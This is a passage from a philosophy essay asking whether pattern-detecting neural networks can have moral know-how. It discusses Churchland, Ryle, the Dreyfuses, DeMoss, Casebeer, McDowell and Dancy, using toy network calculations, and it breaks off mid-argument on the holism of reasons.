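# Can Pattern-Detecting Networks Have Moral Know-How?

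## Neural networks, know-how and the question in dispute

Connectionism is the view that neural networks explain cognition better than the rule-based manipulation of sentence-like symbols does. A neural network is a system of simple connected units. Its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections, which training adjusts. Connectionists first tried the idea on tasks such as reading aloud and recognising faces. By the 1990s a few philosophers, the best known being Paul Churchland, had applied it to ethics.

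An ordinary case illustrates their claim. At a dinner, someone jokes about another guest's failed business, and the others laugh. One woman notices that the man's smile has stayed fixed a moment too long. She sees that the joke has humiliated him, so she asks the host, rather loudly, about the wine, and the conversation moves on.

This guest knows that the business failed, but so does everyone else at the table. She also knows what the smile meant, that it mattered more than the fun, and that a question about wine would help, whereas rebuking the joker would have made things worse. If asked what rule she followed, she might only be able to say "it was getting awkward". Churchland and others who share his view say that she has a trained skill in recognising and responding to situations, and that neural networks show how a system can learn and store such a skill.

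Critics object that networks only detect patterns, and that moral reasoning is too complex, or of the wrong kind, for a pattern detector. Working out whether one owes a man an apology on behalf of everyone at the table does not look like pattern detection, though noticing his fixed smile may be.

Connectionists reply that the objection underrates pattern detection. They say that a large part of moral competence consists in seeing a situation correctly, and that a network can respond to patterns too subtle for anyone to write down as a rule. *A Short Connectionism Primer* (2005), a blog post introducing the subject to readers interested in moral psychology, accepts the critics' description. It says that connectionist models "are essentially pattern detectors" and that moral judgment is a form of pattern recognition.

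### How a network works

Pattern detection here means responding in the same way to inputs that share a structure, including new ones. A network does this using only units, connections and numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* sorts the units into input units, which receive information, output units, which carry the result, and hidden units in between. Each connection has a weight. Activity in the sending unit raises activity in the receiving unit if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

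Every hidden or output unit does the same small calculation. It multiplies each input by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a function f. The lecture slides *Units in Neural Networks* describe the calculation in this form:

output = f(sum of weight × input, plus bias)

Suppose that a single unit has to rate acts as acceptable or not, and that it receives two inputs. The input "harm" is 1 if the act hurts someone and 0 if it does not; "consent" is 1 if the person affected has agreed. Let the weight on harm be −2, the weight on consent +1.5, and the bias 0.2. A punch in a boxing match has harm = 1 and consent = 1, so the total is

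(−2 × 1) + (1.5 × 1) + 0.2 = −0.3

If f is a threshold at zero, the unit stays off and the punch counts as unacceptable. If f is the common S-shaped function that maps any total to a value between 0 and 1, the output is about 0.43, slightly on the unacceptable side. The same punch thrown in the street, without consent, gives a total of −1.8 and an output of about 0.14.

These weights get boxing wrong, at least by the lights of a trainer who has labelled the case 1, for acceptable. Training corrects them a little at a time. The simplest rule descends from Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, which Minneker (2026), in *Neural Networks*, calls the first learnable neural architecture: change each weight in proportion to the error. In full, the change equals the learning rate, times the target minus the output, times the input on that connection. Take a rate of 0.1, a target of 1, an output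 of 0.4 (rounding the 0.43 above) and an input of 1:

0.1 × (1 − 0.4) × 1 = 0.06

The weight on consent therefore rises from 1.5 to 1.56. The weight on harm also rises, from −2 to −1.94, because harm was present too, and the bias goes up by the same amount. On a second run of the case, the output is about 0.47 instead of 0.43. The rule adjusts the weights on all active inputs, so it can't single out consent as what made the punch acceptable. The choice of training cases matters so much because only a run of further cases, some with harm and no consent, will bring the weight on harm back down.

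However it is trained, a single unit has only one weight for consent, so consent always pushes the total in the same direction by the same amount, whatever else is true of the case. Hidden units remove this limitation because they can respond to combinations of inputs and pass those responses on. But they are difficult to train because the trainer supplies no targets for them. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published in 1986, solves this problem by working backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each earlier weight contributed. Every weight in the network can then be adjusted to reduce the error.

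Training of this kind typically takes hundreds of thousands of rounds of adjustment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If it goes well, the network also gives the desired output for cases outside the training set. But deep networks, which have many hidden layers, can memorise the "correct" answer to every item in a large data set, even when the experimenters have assigned the answers at random. A network that has done this fails completely on new items.

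What the hidden units learn is easiest to describe geometrically. If a hidden layer has only two units, any state of the layer is a pair of numbers, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. If one insulting remark produces the pattern (0.9, 0.1) and another produces (0.8, 0.2), the two points are about 0.14 apart. A compliment that produces (0.1, 0.9) is about 1.13 from the first insult. With a thousand units, the space has a thousand dimensions, but distance works the same way. The network's activation space is the space of all possible patterns of activity across a layer, and similar patterns lie close together in it.

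NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in 1987 to pronounce English text, is a real example. Analysis of its hidden layer revealed one characteristic pattern of activity for vowels and another for consonants, each spread across all the hidden units rather than confined to a single unit.

The networks described so far are feedforward, meaning that activity runs only from input to output. With its weights fixed, such a network always gives the same output for the same input. This makes it a poor model of the dinner guest, who sees a joke differently when it is told for the third time at the same man's expense. A recurrent network feeds some of its activity back into itself, so its response depends on its earlier states as well as the present input. In one simple design, an extra set of units copies the state of the hidden layer and returns it with the next input, which gives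 the network a rudimentary memory.

### Rules, weights and language models

Connectionists define their view against the classical theory of mind, which holds that thinking resembles a digital computer processing a symbolic language. A classical program for the boxing case would contain a line such as "if an act harms someone and that person has not consented, forbid it". The program stores this rule as a string of symbols and applies it step by step. A programmer who dislikes the verdict can find the line and rewrite it.

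A neural network stores information in its weights rather than in explicit rules. With two labelled inputs and one unit, the difference seems slight, since anyone could read the three numbers and write an equivalent rule. It grows with hidden layers, where a pattern across many units need not correspond to any word and a single weight contributes to thousands of different responses. Damage usually makes a network's responses somewhat less accurate, whereas a classical computer typically stops working when it loses circuitry.

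The contrast is less sharp than both camps sometimes suggest. Engineers can build a network that mimics a computer's circuits, so networks can in principle do anything that a symbol processor can. Some connectionists, called implementational connectionists, think the brain is a network that runs a symbolic program. The critics' objection to the idea that networks can reason morally can therefore apply only to networks that have learned to detect patterns and do not also implement a classical system of rules and symbols. Churchland's claim is about the same networks.

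Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, belong to this family. Minneker traces their descent from the artificial neuron that McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943, through the perceptron and backpropagation, to the transformer, the 2017 design on which most such models rest. Their units still compute weighted sums, and training still adjusts the weights to reduce an error, now in predicting the next word or piece of a word in a text. Developers usually follow this with further training in answering questions and reasoning in words. The model receives text, with no input marked "harm", so anything in its hidden layers that responds to harm is a product of training.

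A transformer is not recurrent in the strict sense, because activity runs forward through its layers. But each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so it can build on what it has already written.

Networks used for language are still called "neural", but Jurafsky and Martin (2024) note in *Speech and Language Processing* that their modern use no longer draws on the early biological inspirations. Evidence that a language model handles moral cases well is evidence about what a trained network can do. It does not establish that human beings, the subject of Churchland's theory, do it in the same way.

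### Knowing how and knowing that

The idea that the guest's knowledge is a skill is older than connectionism. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers a proposition about what to do and then acts on it. On that view, a chef must recite the recipe before cooking. Ryle replied that people often know how to do something without knowing that any particular rule governs it. A wit can make good jokes and spot bad ones but cannot give a recipe for them, and Ryle says the same of tactful manners.

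His main argument is a regress. People can consider a proposition well or badly, so considering can itself be an intelligent act. If every intelligent act needed an intelligent act of considering before it, the considering would need another before that, and nobody could ever begin. Before the dinner guest can act on "spare people humiliation", for example, she has to pick it out of thousands of maxims, among them "do not interrupt", and picking the right one already takes good sense. She then has to apply it, and no maxim is specific enough to tell her to ask about the wine. Adding a maxim about how to apply maxims does not help, because she would have to apply that one too.

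Intellectualists have a good reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* credits to Carl Ginet. He observed in 1975 that a person leaving a room acts on the knowledge that turning the knob will open the door, without stating this to himself. If factual knowledge can guide action in this way, the regress does not arise. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson went further in 2001 and argued that knowing how to do something just is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way is a way to do it.

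An objection to intellectualism is that someone could watch a swimmer, correctly learn that "that is a way in which you could swim", and still drown. Intellectualists answer that the person must grasp the fact in a distinctively practical way, but their critics suspect that this practical grasp is just the skill under another name. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, thinks that much of this debate misreads Ryle. On her reading, he used "knowing how" and "knowing that" in a technical sense to rebut one doctrine, not to name two types of knowledge. In ordinary talk, a dog that knows how to sit on command also knows that it should sit.

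The argument over networks does not depend on settling this dispute. Ginet's door example and Ryle's example of wit both involve unrehearsed competence, so both sides accept that the guest can act well without reciting a rule. The connectionist needs only that to begin, and moral know-how can then mean the ability to recognise what matters morally in a situation and to act on it well, whether or not one can state a rule.

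Ryle only partly supports the connectionists, however. He points out that nobody calls a well-regulated clock intelligent for keeping good time, or a well-drilled circus seal intelligent for performing its tricks flawlessly. Both satisfy criteria without applying them. A skilled person, by contrast, is ready to notice and correct lapses and to learn from the example of others. Bäckström and Gustafsson argue that for Ryle skill and mere habit differ in category, so that no amount of drill would add up to skill.

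In the training step worked through above, a procedure run by the trainer, outside the unit, compared the output with the target. Most networks also stop adjusting their weights once training ends, so they appear to be in the seal's position. A connectionist can answer that children also get their early corrections from outside, and that a recurrent network, or a language model rereading its own answer, may be able to register a lapse after training. Testing is needed to find out whether such systems do so reliably.

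### Three questions

Much of the dispute conflates three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether a network can reproduce moral verdicts, that is, give a described case the label that people would give it. The second is whether it can have moral know-how. The third is whether it can reason morally, that is, work out what to do or judge by drawing inferences, weighing considerations, and testing and revising its view in light of them.

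Reproducing verdicts is the least demanding of these. A list of cases with answers attached would do it for the cases on the list, and a network that has memorised its training set is no better than such a list. Success on new cases counts for more, but it still falls short of know-how. Ryle remarks that a lout might do exactly what the tactful man did without our thinking him tactful. He places the difference in how a person goes about things, which other occasions can bring out, and not in a hidden inner act. If the lout changed the subject because he was bored, he will change it just as readily when the humiliated man is trying to answer back. Evidence of know-how therefore has to come from many varied situations, including ones where the usual cue is misleading. It also has to include conduct, such as the guest's response to the joke, because a network that outputs "humiliating: 0.93"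 has only classified the joke.

People, too, can have know-how without reasoning, or the reverse. The guest may have drawn no inference, and another diner might argue well about the ethics of ridicule but miss the fixed smile. So the critics could be right that pattern detectors cannot reason morally while Churchland is right that they can have moral know-how. The two views conflict only if moral know-how requires moral reasoning, or if moral reasoning turns out to be a further exercise of the same trained skill.

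The critics' charge concerns what pattern detection can achieve. One can examine that without settling the separate questions of whether a network is conscious and whether anyone could rightly hold it responsible for what it does.

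## Moral knowledge as a trained skill

In 1998 Churchland gave a fairly detailed account of moral knowledge as a trained skill. He regards whatever a network learns in training as a skill. He thinks a morally knowledgeable adult can follow what is happening around her, including what it means for other people, and can act on what she sees. He locates both abilities in the strengths of the connections between her neurons.

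### From faces to moral categories

His model is a network that recognises faces. It learned from a set of photographs to tell faces from other things, men from women, and a handful of named people from one another. Before training, every photograph produced only noise in the hidden layer. Afterwards, the activation space of that layer had a region for faces and a region for everything else. The face region was divided into male and female regions, each with a small area for each person the network could name. The trainers supplied only the photographs and the correct answers, and the divisions formed as the weights changed.

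Churchland suggests that moral training divides a space of brain activity patterns in the same way. The broadest division separates morally significant acts from the rest. Significant acts divide into bad and praiseworthy ones, and the bad ones into lying, cheating, betraying, stealing, tormenting and murdering. Similar vices lie close together and far from virtues. Another space, made up of activity patterns in the neurons that drive the muscles, plays the corresponding role in producing action.

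The centre of each region stands for a typical instance, and the region around it is the prototype. DeMoss, in *Aristotle, Connectionism, and the Morally Excellent Brain*, explains that the centre is an average of the patterns that the relevant training cases produce. Suppose a layer has two units, and three humiliating remarks produce the patterns (0.8, 0.2), (0.9, 0.4) and (1.0, 0.3). Their average, (0.9, 0.3), is the centre for humiliation. Suppose the centre for friendly teasing is (0.2, 0.8). If the joke about the dinner guest's failed business produces (0.7, 0.4), it is about 0.22 from the humiliation centre and 0.64 from the teasing centre, so the network treats it as a humiliation.

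Churchland drew his moral space with three axes, although the real one would have as many axes as the layer has neurons. He labelled the drawing conjectural, which matters because he had a trained network to support his account of faces but none to support his account of vices. A photograph also contains everything needed to tell whether it shows a face, whereas a remark may be a betrayal only because of what the speaker promised last month. Churchland answers that the brain is recurrent, so background information keeps flowing into the layer that interprets the scene. That explains how a promise could affect the pattern of activity in that layer. Experiments would still have to show whether training on real moral cases produces anything like his neat hierarchy.

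### Perception, learning and character

On this account, moral perception happens when a scene produces a pattern close enough to a moral prototype the person has already learned. As in ordinary perception, people's interests and what they have just seen or heard influence what they perceive, and they jump to conclusions from partial evidence.

Churchland's 2015 paper *Rules* gives a classroom example. A child sees Johnny quietly take a banana from the lunch bag next to Michael and immediately tells Johnny off. Seeing the act as theft leads the child to expect that the banana is Michael's, that Michael will be upset, and that there will be a noisy row unless someone steps in. The child may be wrong, because Michael may have stolen the banana from Johnny earlier while everyone else was too frightened to say so. In that case, Johnny has suffered both the theft and an unfair scolding. If enough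 of the expectations fail, the activity in the child's brain moves to a different prototype, and the child suddenly sees the scene differently.

An ambiguous situation activates more than one prototype, each calling for an act incompatible with the others. In the invented space above, a remark at (0.55, 0.55) lies about 0.43 from both humiliation and teasing, so a little background information can move it closer to either. In Churchland's example, a person has heard a trivial but hurtful slur on a friend and can't decide whether to spare the friend's feelings or be frank with him. Two people with the same upbringing may disagree about such a case because they know and care about different things. People whose upbringings have given them different prototypes may find it hard even to discuss the case.

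Learning these prototypes takes many examples and a long time, and simple skills have to come before subtle ones. A narrow or skewed set of examples produces distorted categories. Churchland points out that children who grow up in bad surroundings often learn perfectly well, but the prototypes they acquire more or less work at home and then fail in the wider society. These children learn by the same mechanism as children in good surroundings, so something other than the mechanism has to distinguish a good moral education from a bad one.

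A person's moral character is their individual profile of these skills. Churchland regards sudden moral conversions as a romantic fiction. Someone might adopt a set of rules in an afternoon, and might even give one desire permanent priority by an act of will, but skills of perception and conduct take decades to develop. He compares this to schooling, where children do not earn a diploma on the first day. He also welcomes a variety of characters, because he thinks a community learns from many well-informed attempts at living.

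Churchland's account also covers moral theory. Hobbes, for example, presented all obligations as terms of a social contract. Churchland thinks someone who comes to see them that way has learned to process many familiar cases so that they all activate an additional prototype, one she previously used only for agreements. If the theory is good, her views become simpler and more consistent, and she can deal with new kinds of problems. He thinks stating the theory as a set of axioms is a minor instance of this process.

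### Four arguments against rules

Many philosophers have started from rules rather than skill. Churchland quotes a textbook by Robert Solomon that defines morality as "a set of fundamental rules that guide our actions", and gives four reasons to doubt that such rules guide people who act well.

Chimpanzees, wolves, baboons and lions have no language for stating rules, yet they live in a social order that the adults enforce and the young have to learn. An adult chimpanzee will scold a juvenile that steals food from an infant, and even give the food back. Lions share a kill among those that hunted it. If these animals behave well without rules, then good behaviour does not depend on rules.

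Churchland calls the lions' sharing "distributive justice", but lions would also leave food for others if they had merely learned which companions not to provoke. Even if the chimpanzee acts for the infant's sake, it cannot ask whether its group divides food fairly, a question people often argue about. The animals are good evidence that a social skill can exist without stated rules, but poor evidence about the parts of human morality that they lack.

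The human evidence comes from a relative the family called Aunt Betty. A stroke had left her with global aphasia, unable to produce or understand language in any form. She could still drive, shop and cook. She also comforted tearful children and shared out the pastries fairly at lunch. Churchland thinks she could no longer understand rules and evidently did not need them to act this way.

Aunt Betty had acquired her morals before she lost her language, so the fact that she kept them afterwards doesn't show that she could have acquired them without it. The case is also a single family anecdote, told some three decades later, about a woman doing familiar things. Churchland reports no test of how she handled an unfamiliar problem, such as two children who had each been promised the last pastry.

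Churchland also gives an example involving someone whose language is intact. A Georgia congressman went on a television comedy show to defend displaying the Ten Commandments as the foundation of morality, but could name only three when the host asked him to list them. Churchland, who admits that he could not have named them all either, considers the man decent and infers that his decency does not depend on a memorised list. The inference is reasonable but limited, since the three commandments the congressman remembered were about lying, stealing and killing, the ones a person is most likely to need.

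The argument from expertise is stronger. A point guard, the basketball player who directs his team's attack, can tell a novice to bring the ball down the floor and pass it to whichever teammate has the best chance of scoring. This advice is correct but nearly useless, because the novice still doesn't know how to dribble, disguise a pass, or notice a chance that lasts half a second. Even if he memorised 10,000 more rules, he could not find the right one in time. Churchland thinks that pianists, chess masters, and moral experts are in the same position as the point guard.

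Moral conduct, however, can lack the clear feedback that basketball and piano provide. A basketball player who passes badly sees the other team take the ball, and a pianist hears the wrong note. A man who handles his father's last illness badly may never find out, and his sisters may disagree about whether he handled it badly. This is a particular problem for connectionists, because a network cannot learn without a target. Where people dispute the target, it is unclear what the practice is improving.

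Churchland uses chess again to argue that consulting rules would take too long. Suppose that each player has about 30 legal moves at every turn. A program that looks two cycles ahead, a cycle being one move by each side, must evaluate

30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000

sequences. Looking four cycles ahead means 30 to the power of 8, or about 656 billion, which he rounds up to a trillion. At 100 million evaluations a second, a computer would need 10,000 seconds for a trillion of them, nearly three hours. Pruning the unpromising moves brings the time down to something practical, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by applying rules at enormous speed. But no process in the brain repeats more than about 100 times a second. At one evaluation per repetition, the same trillion would take more than 300 years.

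The sum counts possible futures, but a person who wonders whether she may keep a found wallet does not have to search through a trillion of them. Churchland would presumably answer that "do not steal" settles very little by itself, and that rules detailed enough to cover all of social life would fill a library. A better objection is that a brain could apply such rules tacitly and in parallel. Churchland himself explains the speed of moral perception by parallel processing. He describes a toy network that sorts faces into five emotions with 327,680 connections. At the same ratio of connections to prototypes, he calculates, the brain's 100 trillion connections could hold about 1.5 billion prototypes, which he presents as a theoretical upper limit. If the brain can compare a scene with a vast number of prototypes at once, speed alone is no reason to deny that it could check the scene against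 as many rules.

### Does a rule need a language?

*Applied Metascience of Neuroethics*, Boelsen's published commentary on Churchland's paper, supports the paper's conclusions. Boelsen remarks in passing that all the problems it raises for rule-based accounts rest on the assumption that rules "in the literal sense require a language", but he does not question that assumption.

If a rule is a sentence that someone can state, teach and discuss, the assumption is true by definition. Chimpanzees then have no rules, and Aunt Betty had lost hers. But a defender of rules may mean instructions that the brain stores in its own code and applies without the person knowing it. The symbolic language of the classical theory is distinct from English, so a stroke could destroy a woman's English and leave the inner language intact. A chimpanzee might have an inner language too. Neither case is therefore evidence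 against tacit rules of this kind.

People also use "rule" more loosely, for any regularity that behaviour fits. In the boxing example, the single unit's ratings of punches fit a rule about harm and consent, although the unit stores only three numbers and no sentence stating the rule. In this sense every trained network follows rules, and connectionists have no reason to deny it.

Churchland has therefore made a good case against the view that people behave well by consulting rules they could state. He has not ruled out tacit rules, or refuted philosophers who use principles to explain what makes acts right. A utilitarian can agree that kind people rarely think about the general happiness and still hold that their kindness is right because it promotes that happiness.

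In principle, tacit rules and prototypes should produce different patterns of judgment. A rule against stealing applies equally to every act that meets its conditions, whereas acts can resemble a prototype of stealing to different degrees. People who use a prototype should therefore be quicker and surer about a snatched handbag than about a library book that someone has kept for ten years. But a rule containing a vague word such as "take" might also make people hesitate over the library book, so hesitation alone would not show which they were using. The tendency to jump to conclusions, which Churchland cites as a mark of moral perception, fits his account well, but it would also fit a system that applies rules hastily.

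### From rules to expertise

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, reached a similar view of mature moral skill by describing how it feels to learn something. In *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (1991), they distinguish five stages of learning and illustrate them with driving and chess.

| Stage | What guides the learner | Driver | Chess player |
|---|---|---|---|
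| Novice | Strict rules about features that anyone can recognise | Changes gear at a set speed | Exchanges pieces whenever the captured ones are worth more |
| Advanced beginner | Maxims about things learned from examples | Changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing | Attacks a weakened king's side |
| Competent | A deliberately chosen plan, which limits what needs attention | Works out that he is taking a bend too fast, then decides whether to brake | Decides to attack the king and ignores losses that do not affect the attack |
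| Proficient | An immediate sense of the situation, followed by thought about what to do | Senses that he is too fast for a wet bend, then decides whether to brake | Sees that he should attack, then calculates how |
| Expert | An immediate response | Lifts his foot from the accelerator | Plays a strong move within seconds |

They support the last row with a small experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international master, had to add numbers he heard at about one per second while playing chess at five seconds a move. He more than held his own over a series of games against a slightly weaker, master-level player. He can hardly have been analysing the positions consciously, although we can't tell from one player's results what his brain was doing instead.

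The Dreyfuses imagine a child who has learned never to lie. A killer asks where her friend is, and she tells him. Her guilt over the friend's death leads her to adopt the maxim that she should never lie except when the truth might get someone seriously hurt. That maxim will also lead to regret sooner or later. After enough experience, she tells the truth or lies as the situation requires, without consulting a rule or maxim.

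Unlike Churchland's account, this one gives stated rules a real role at the start of learning. It also suggests how language might have helped Aunt Betty long before her stroke. Dreyfus and Dreyfus add, however, that a learner needs considerable background skill, picked up by imitation and trial and error, before rules are any use to her.

The Dreyfuses reject the view that people become morally mature by learning to act on principles. Wright notes in *Is Ethics a Skill?* that, on their account, moral development leads away from principles. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had put universal principles at the highest stage of moral development. In one of his test cases, Heinz cannot afford the drug that would save his wife's life and wonders whether to steal it. Kohlberg's most advanced subjects reasoned that the right to life outranks the right to property. A girl called Amy, whom Carol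 Gilligan discusses, looked instead for a way to persuade the druggist without breaking off relations with him. Kohlberg's scale would rate her as less mature. The Dreyfuses think she acted as experts do, staying involved in the situation and looking for more information until one course stands out.

They argue only that, if their model of skill is correct, ethical conduct should develop in the same way in so far as it is a form of expertise. They then challenge Jürgen Habermas, who built on Kohlberg's work, to explain why it should develop differently. Their own paper contains part of an answer. They concede that ethics has no criterion of success as clear as winning a chess game or getting round a bend without skidding off the road. A learner must also feel the right things about the outcome. A driver who enjoys skidding will not become a good ordinary driver, though he might do well as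 a stunt driver. Regret does roughly the same job for the moral learner as the error does for a network, and someone has to determine what she should regret.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that expert ethical conduct is whatever the already accepted ethical experts do and approve. They admit that this is circular but deny that the circle is vicious. However, in a slave-owning town, the accepted experts might approve of returning a runaway to his master, and a girl who learned well from them would regret having hidden him. The Dreyfuses grant that people may legitimately question whether their community's customs are just. They say such criticism needs an independent source of justification, which their model is not meant to provide.

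They also see a role for principles in emergencies. Someone in an overcrowded lifeboat may have no relevant experience and then has to rely on principles, as a beginner does. They expect the resulting decisions to be crude.

### Aristotle's good person and Casebeer's functions

Churchland counts himself among the philosophers who follow Aristotle in treating moral knowledge as a matter of trained virtues, and DeMoss tries to match Churchland's theory with Aristotle's part by part. On DeMoss's reading of Aristotle, a good person learns the right ends by induction from particular cases, comes to desire them through habit, and recognises the means to them by practical insight, which Aristotle calls *nous*.

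Consider a child whose parents tell her to give Bobby a turn, to return another boy's ball, and to pay for the window she broke. Each command names something to do, and at first she may see no connection between them. In time she recognises all of them as ways of being fair, and concludes that fairness is what she should aim at. DeMoss writes the induction and the later deliberation as the same three statements in opposite orders. In deliberation she reasons:

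1. Fairness is what I should aim at.
2. Giving Bobby a turn is a way of being fair.
3. So I should give Bobby a turn.

The induction starts from many instances of the third statement and uses the second to reach the first. He adds that real people need not go through these steps explicitly.

The parents' commands also serve as a training set. As the child's weights adjust to them, her hidden layers come to respond similarly to situations that call for fairness. For DeMoss, the resulting activity is both a recognition of the goal and a disposition to pursue it, so the same training accounts for induction and habit. Practical insight also requires getting from a category to an act that suits the circumstances. His first example is a crab, which must turn the sight of food into a well-timed movement of its pincers.

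He then imagines an undergraduate waiting for lunch. She is about to take a ham sandwich but hesitates because she has been reading about animal rights. Her brain already has a pattern for a suffering person nearby, which disposes her to help. Pigs resemble persons in some ways, and the pattern for suffering pigs now lies uncomfortably close to the one for suffering persons. She leaves the sandwich. According to DeMoss, she has perceived a new means to an end she already had, because refusing to eat pigs is a way of relieving suffering.

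The match shows that a connectionist brain could have Aristotle's virtues. DeMoss makes the stronger claim that connectionism accounts for them best, but he does not examine in any detail how a rule-based theory would explain the same abilities. A defender of tacit rules could say that the student applied a rule about suffering to a case she had previously overlooked, and the three-line deliberation above looks rather like a rule at work. Nor does the closeness of two patterns make the student right, since reading cookery books instead might have moved her pattern for ham closer to her pattern for cheese.

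In a note, DeMoss describes a disagreement among connectionists that bears on his example of the student. Daniel Dennett accepts that the brain is a network, but argues that a creature needs a natural language to pull its concepts out of the network and manipulate them. Churchland replies that recurrent networks can produce an unfolding sequence of thoughts without language. DeMoss agrees with Churchland, but the student in his example hesitates because of something she has read, so language helps change what she sees.

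Both DeMoss and the Dreyfuses leave the learner dependent on the quality of her training. Churchland said in 1998 that a theory of the brain would no more yield a theory of justice than a theory of how stars evolve. William Casebeer, whose dissertation committee Churchland chaired, was more ambitious. His dissertation, *Natural Ethical Facts* (2001), the basis for his 2003 book, argues that moral claims reduce to claims about biological function, and that a connectionist brain could acquire the practical skill of living by them.

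A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping explains why hearts have persisted. Casebeer applies the same reasoning to humans, emphasising recent evolutionary history, and holds that people live well when they fulfil their functions. He concludes that these functions favour deep friendships, truth-telling, the relief of suffering, liberal and democratic institutions, and some variety in how people live. If he is right, the moral learner has a standard that does not depend on her teachers' approval.

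In a review of Casebeer's book *Natural Ethical Facts*, Levy doubts that evolution picks out only the admirable functions. Sociability has helped people flourish, but betrayal sometimes has too. Studies in game theory have found that cooperation is often beneficial, but that cheating is more beneficial under the right conditions. Biologists such as Robert Trivers have therefore argued that evolution probably gave people a tendency to look for chances to benefit by cheating. People can also be friendly within their group while exploiting, enslaving or killing outsiders, and some accounts of early human life describe constant war between groups. Levy sees no grounds for Casebeer to count sociability as a function but exclude these other behaviors.

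He also complains that the book gives few examples of functions and does not show how recent evolution selects them, and he calls these chapters "a promissory note". He is gentler about the chapters on moral cognition, since the research they would need had barely begun, but he finds little in them that Hubert Dreyfus and the philosopher Andy Clark had not already said. The objection about betrayal is more damaging, because more detail would not obviously remove it. People can become skilled at cheating through the same kind of practice that makes others trustworthy, and if both dispositions helped their ancestors, evolutionary history alone does not determine which one a moral education should train.

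## Detecting morally relevant features and responding to them

The connectionists reply that much of morality consists in noticing what matters and being moved by it, which requires several abilities. The dinner guest detected that the joke had humiliated the man, recognized that his humiliation was morally relevant, judged that it mattered more than the other guests' fun, and acted by asking about the wine.

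A person can have some of these abilities without the others. A guest who is looking at his plate doesn't detect the humiliation. His neighbour may detect it but think it irrelevant, because he assumes that anyone who fails in business must put up with jokes about it. Someone else may agree that it is relevant but think that a good laugh outweighs it. And a guest who thinks somebody ought to step in may still go on eating. Even if a network can detect humiliation, the connectionist still has to explain how it could recognise that the humiliation is relevant, weigh it and act on it.

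### McDowell on virtue as perception

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that virtue is a kind of perceptual capacity. A kind person reliably behaves kindly when the situation requires it. Her reason for acting is her awareness that the situation calls for it, whereas a lioness defending her cubs acts from blind instinct. She does not need the concept of kindness, because she can think of her act as just "the thing to do". If she also needed the reward of a good reputation, her act would not count as kindness, so her sensitivity to what situations require fully explains her kind acts. Since a virtue is whatever state explains the acts that display it, McDowell concludes that the virtue is this sensitivity.

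McDowell holds that virtue is one complex sensitivity rather than a separate one for each virtue, and that the names of the virtues mark similarities among its results. Suppose a woman is dividing up her mother's furniture. Her son will be upset if his cousin gets the piano, but the grandmother promised it to the cousin. Someone who responded only to feelings would give it to the son. If kindness is to produce only right acts, a kind person must also be able to tell when a right matters more than someone's feelings, which is part of fairness. The same argument applies to every pair of virtues. A network built on this view could not consist of independent detectors for kindness, fairness and courage. What one part detected would have to affect how the others responded.

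McDowell denies that anyone could write down all the principles needed to account for such a sensitivity. With such principles, a person could know that one should comfort friends in trouble, notice that a friend is in trouble, and deduce that she should comfort him. However carefully someone drafted the code, he thinks, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike even its author as wrong. He gives little direct argument for this, saying that the opposite should seem implausible "to an unprejudiced eye". He mostly attacks the assumption that people can be consistent only by following a principle that someone could state. He has therefore not refuted a philosopher who thinks that a sufficiently long code would work, although nobody has produced one.

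McDowell replaces the principles with a sense of what is salient. Suppose a woman misses a party to comfort a friend. Her concern for her friends and her awareness that this one is in trouble don't fully explain what she did, because they would equally explain the conduct of someone who comforted a friend while thinking that she ought to be at home with a sick child. We also need to know that the first woman saw her friend's trouble as the fact that mattered, among all those that might have moved her. McDowell thinks that no ranking of concerns drawn up in advance could pick out the right fact on every occasion.

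He adds that the salient reason silences the others instead of outweighing them. When courage requires someone to face a danger, she does not see the danger as any reason to leave. If she has to overcome an inclination to run, she shows only self-control. The size of the risk still helps settle whether courage requires her to face it. This is a demanding picture of courage, since a firefighter who is frightened on the stairs but keeps climbing seems brave. A connectionist can stay neutral on whether courage is this demanding and still accept that a consideration that usually counts may sometimes not count at all.

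In *Artificial virtuous agents*, Stenseke (2021) rightly rejects a simple argument, based on a view like McDowell's, that no machine could be virtuous because machines follow rules and virtuous people do not. A network's units follow rules for multiplying, adding and passing on the result, not rules about kindness. If nobody can codify virtue, that is a problem for a programmer trying to write out the rules of kindness. It may even be a reason to train a network on cases instead.

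### Holism and a network with one hidden unit

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy defends a more general claim about reasons. This claim, the holism of reasons, is that a feature which favours an act in one situation may count against it, or not count at all, in another. He begins with reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. It is no longer any reason to believe that the thing is red, not even a weak one outweighed by what I know about the drug.

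Dancy thinks that moral reasons work in the same way. It is usually good to be considerate, but that is no reason to wipe a torturer's brow. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favour if the law intrudes on private life and someone wants to protest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses a funny remark to distinguish several ways context can matter. A receptive audience enables the humour to be a reason for making the remark. A gloomy mood that needs lifting makes it a stronger reason. If the remark is also offensive, the offence may defeat the reason altogether. At the dinner, the laughter arguably counted against the joke, because the more the others enjoyed it, the worse it was for the man.

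A small network can represent a case like this, but a single weighted sum cannot. Let p = 1 if an act gives pleasure and c = 1 if it is cruel, and let each be 0 otherwise. Suppose that pleasure makes a harmless act better by 1 and a cruel act worse by 1. The weight on p would have to be +1 for harmless acts and −1 for cruel ones, but a weighted sum has only one weight on p. The boxing unit could not vary the effect of consent for the same reason. Passing the sum through an S-shaped function does not help, because a larger sum always gives a larger output.

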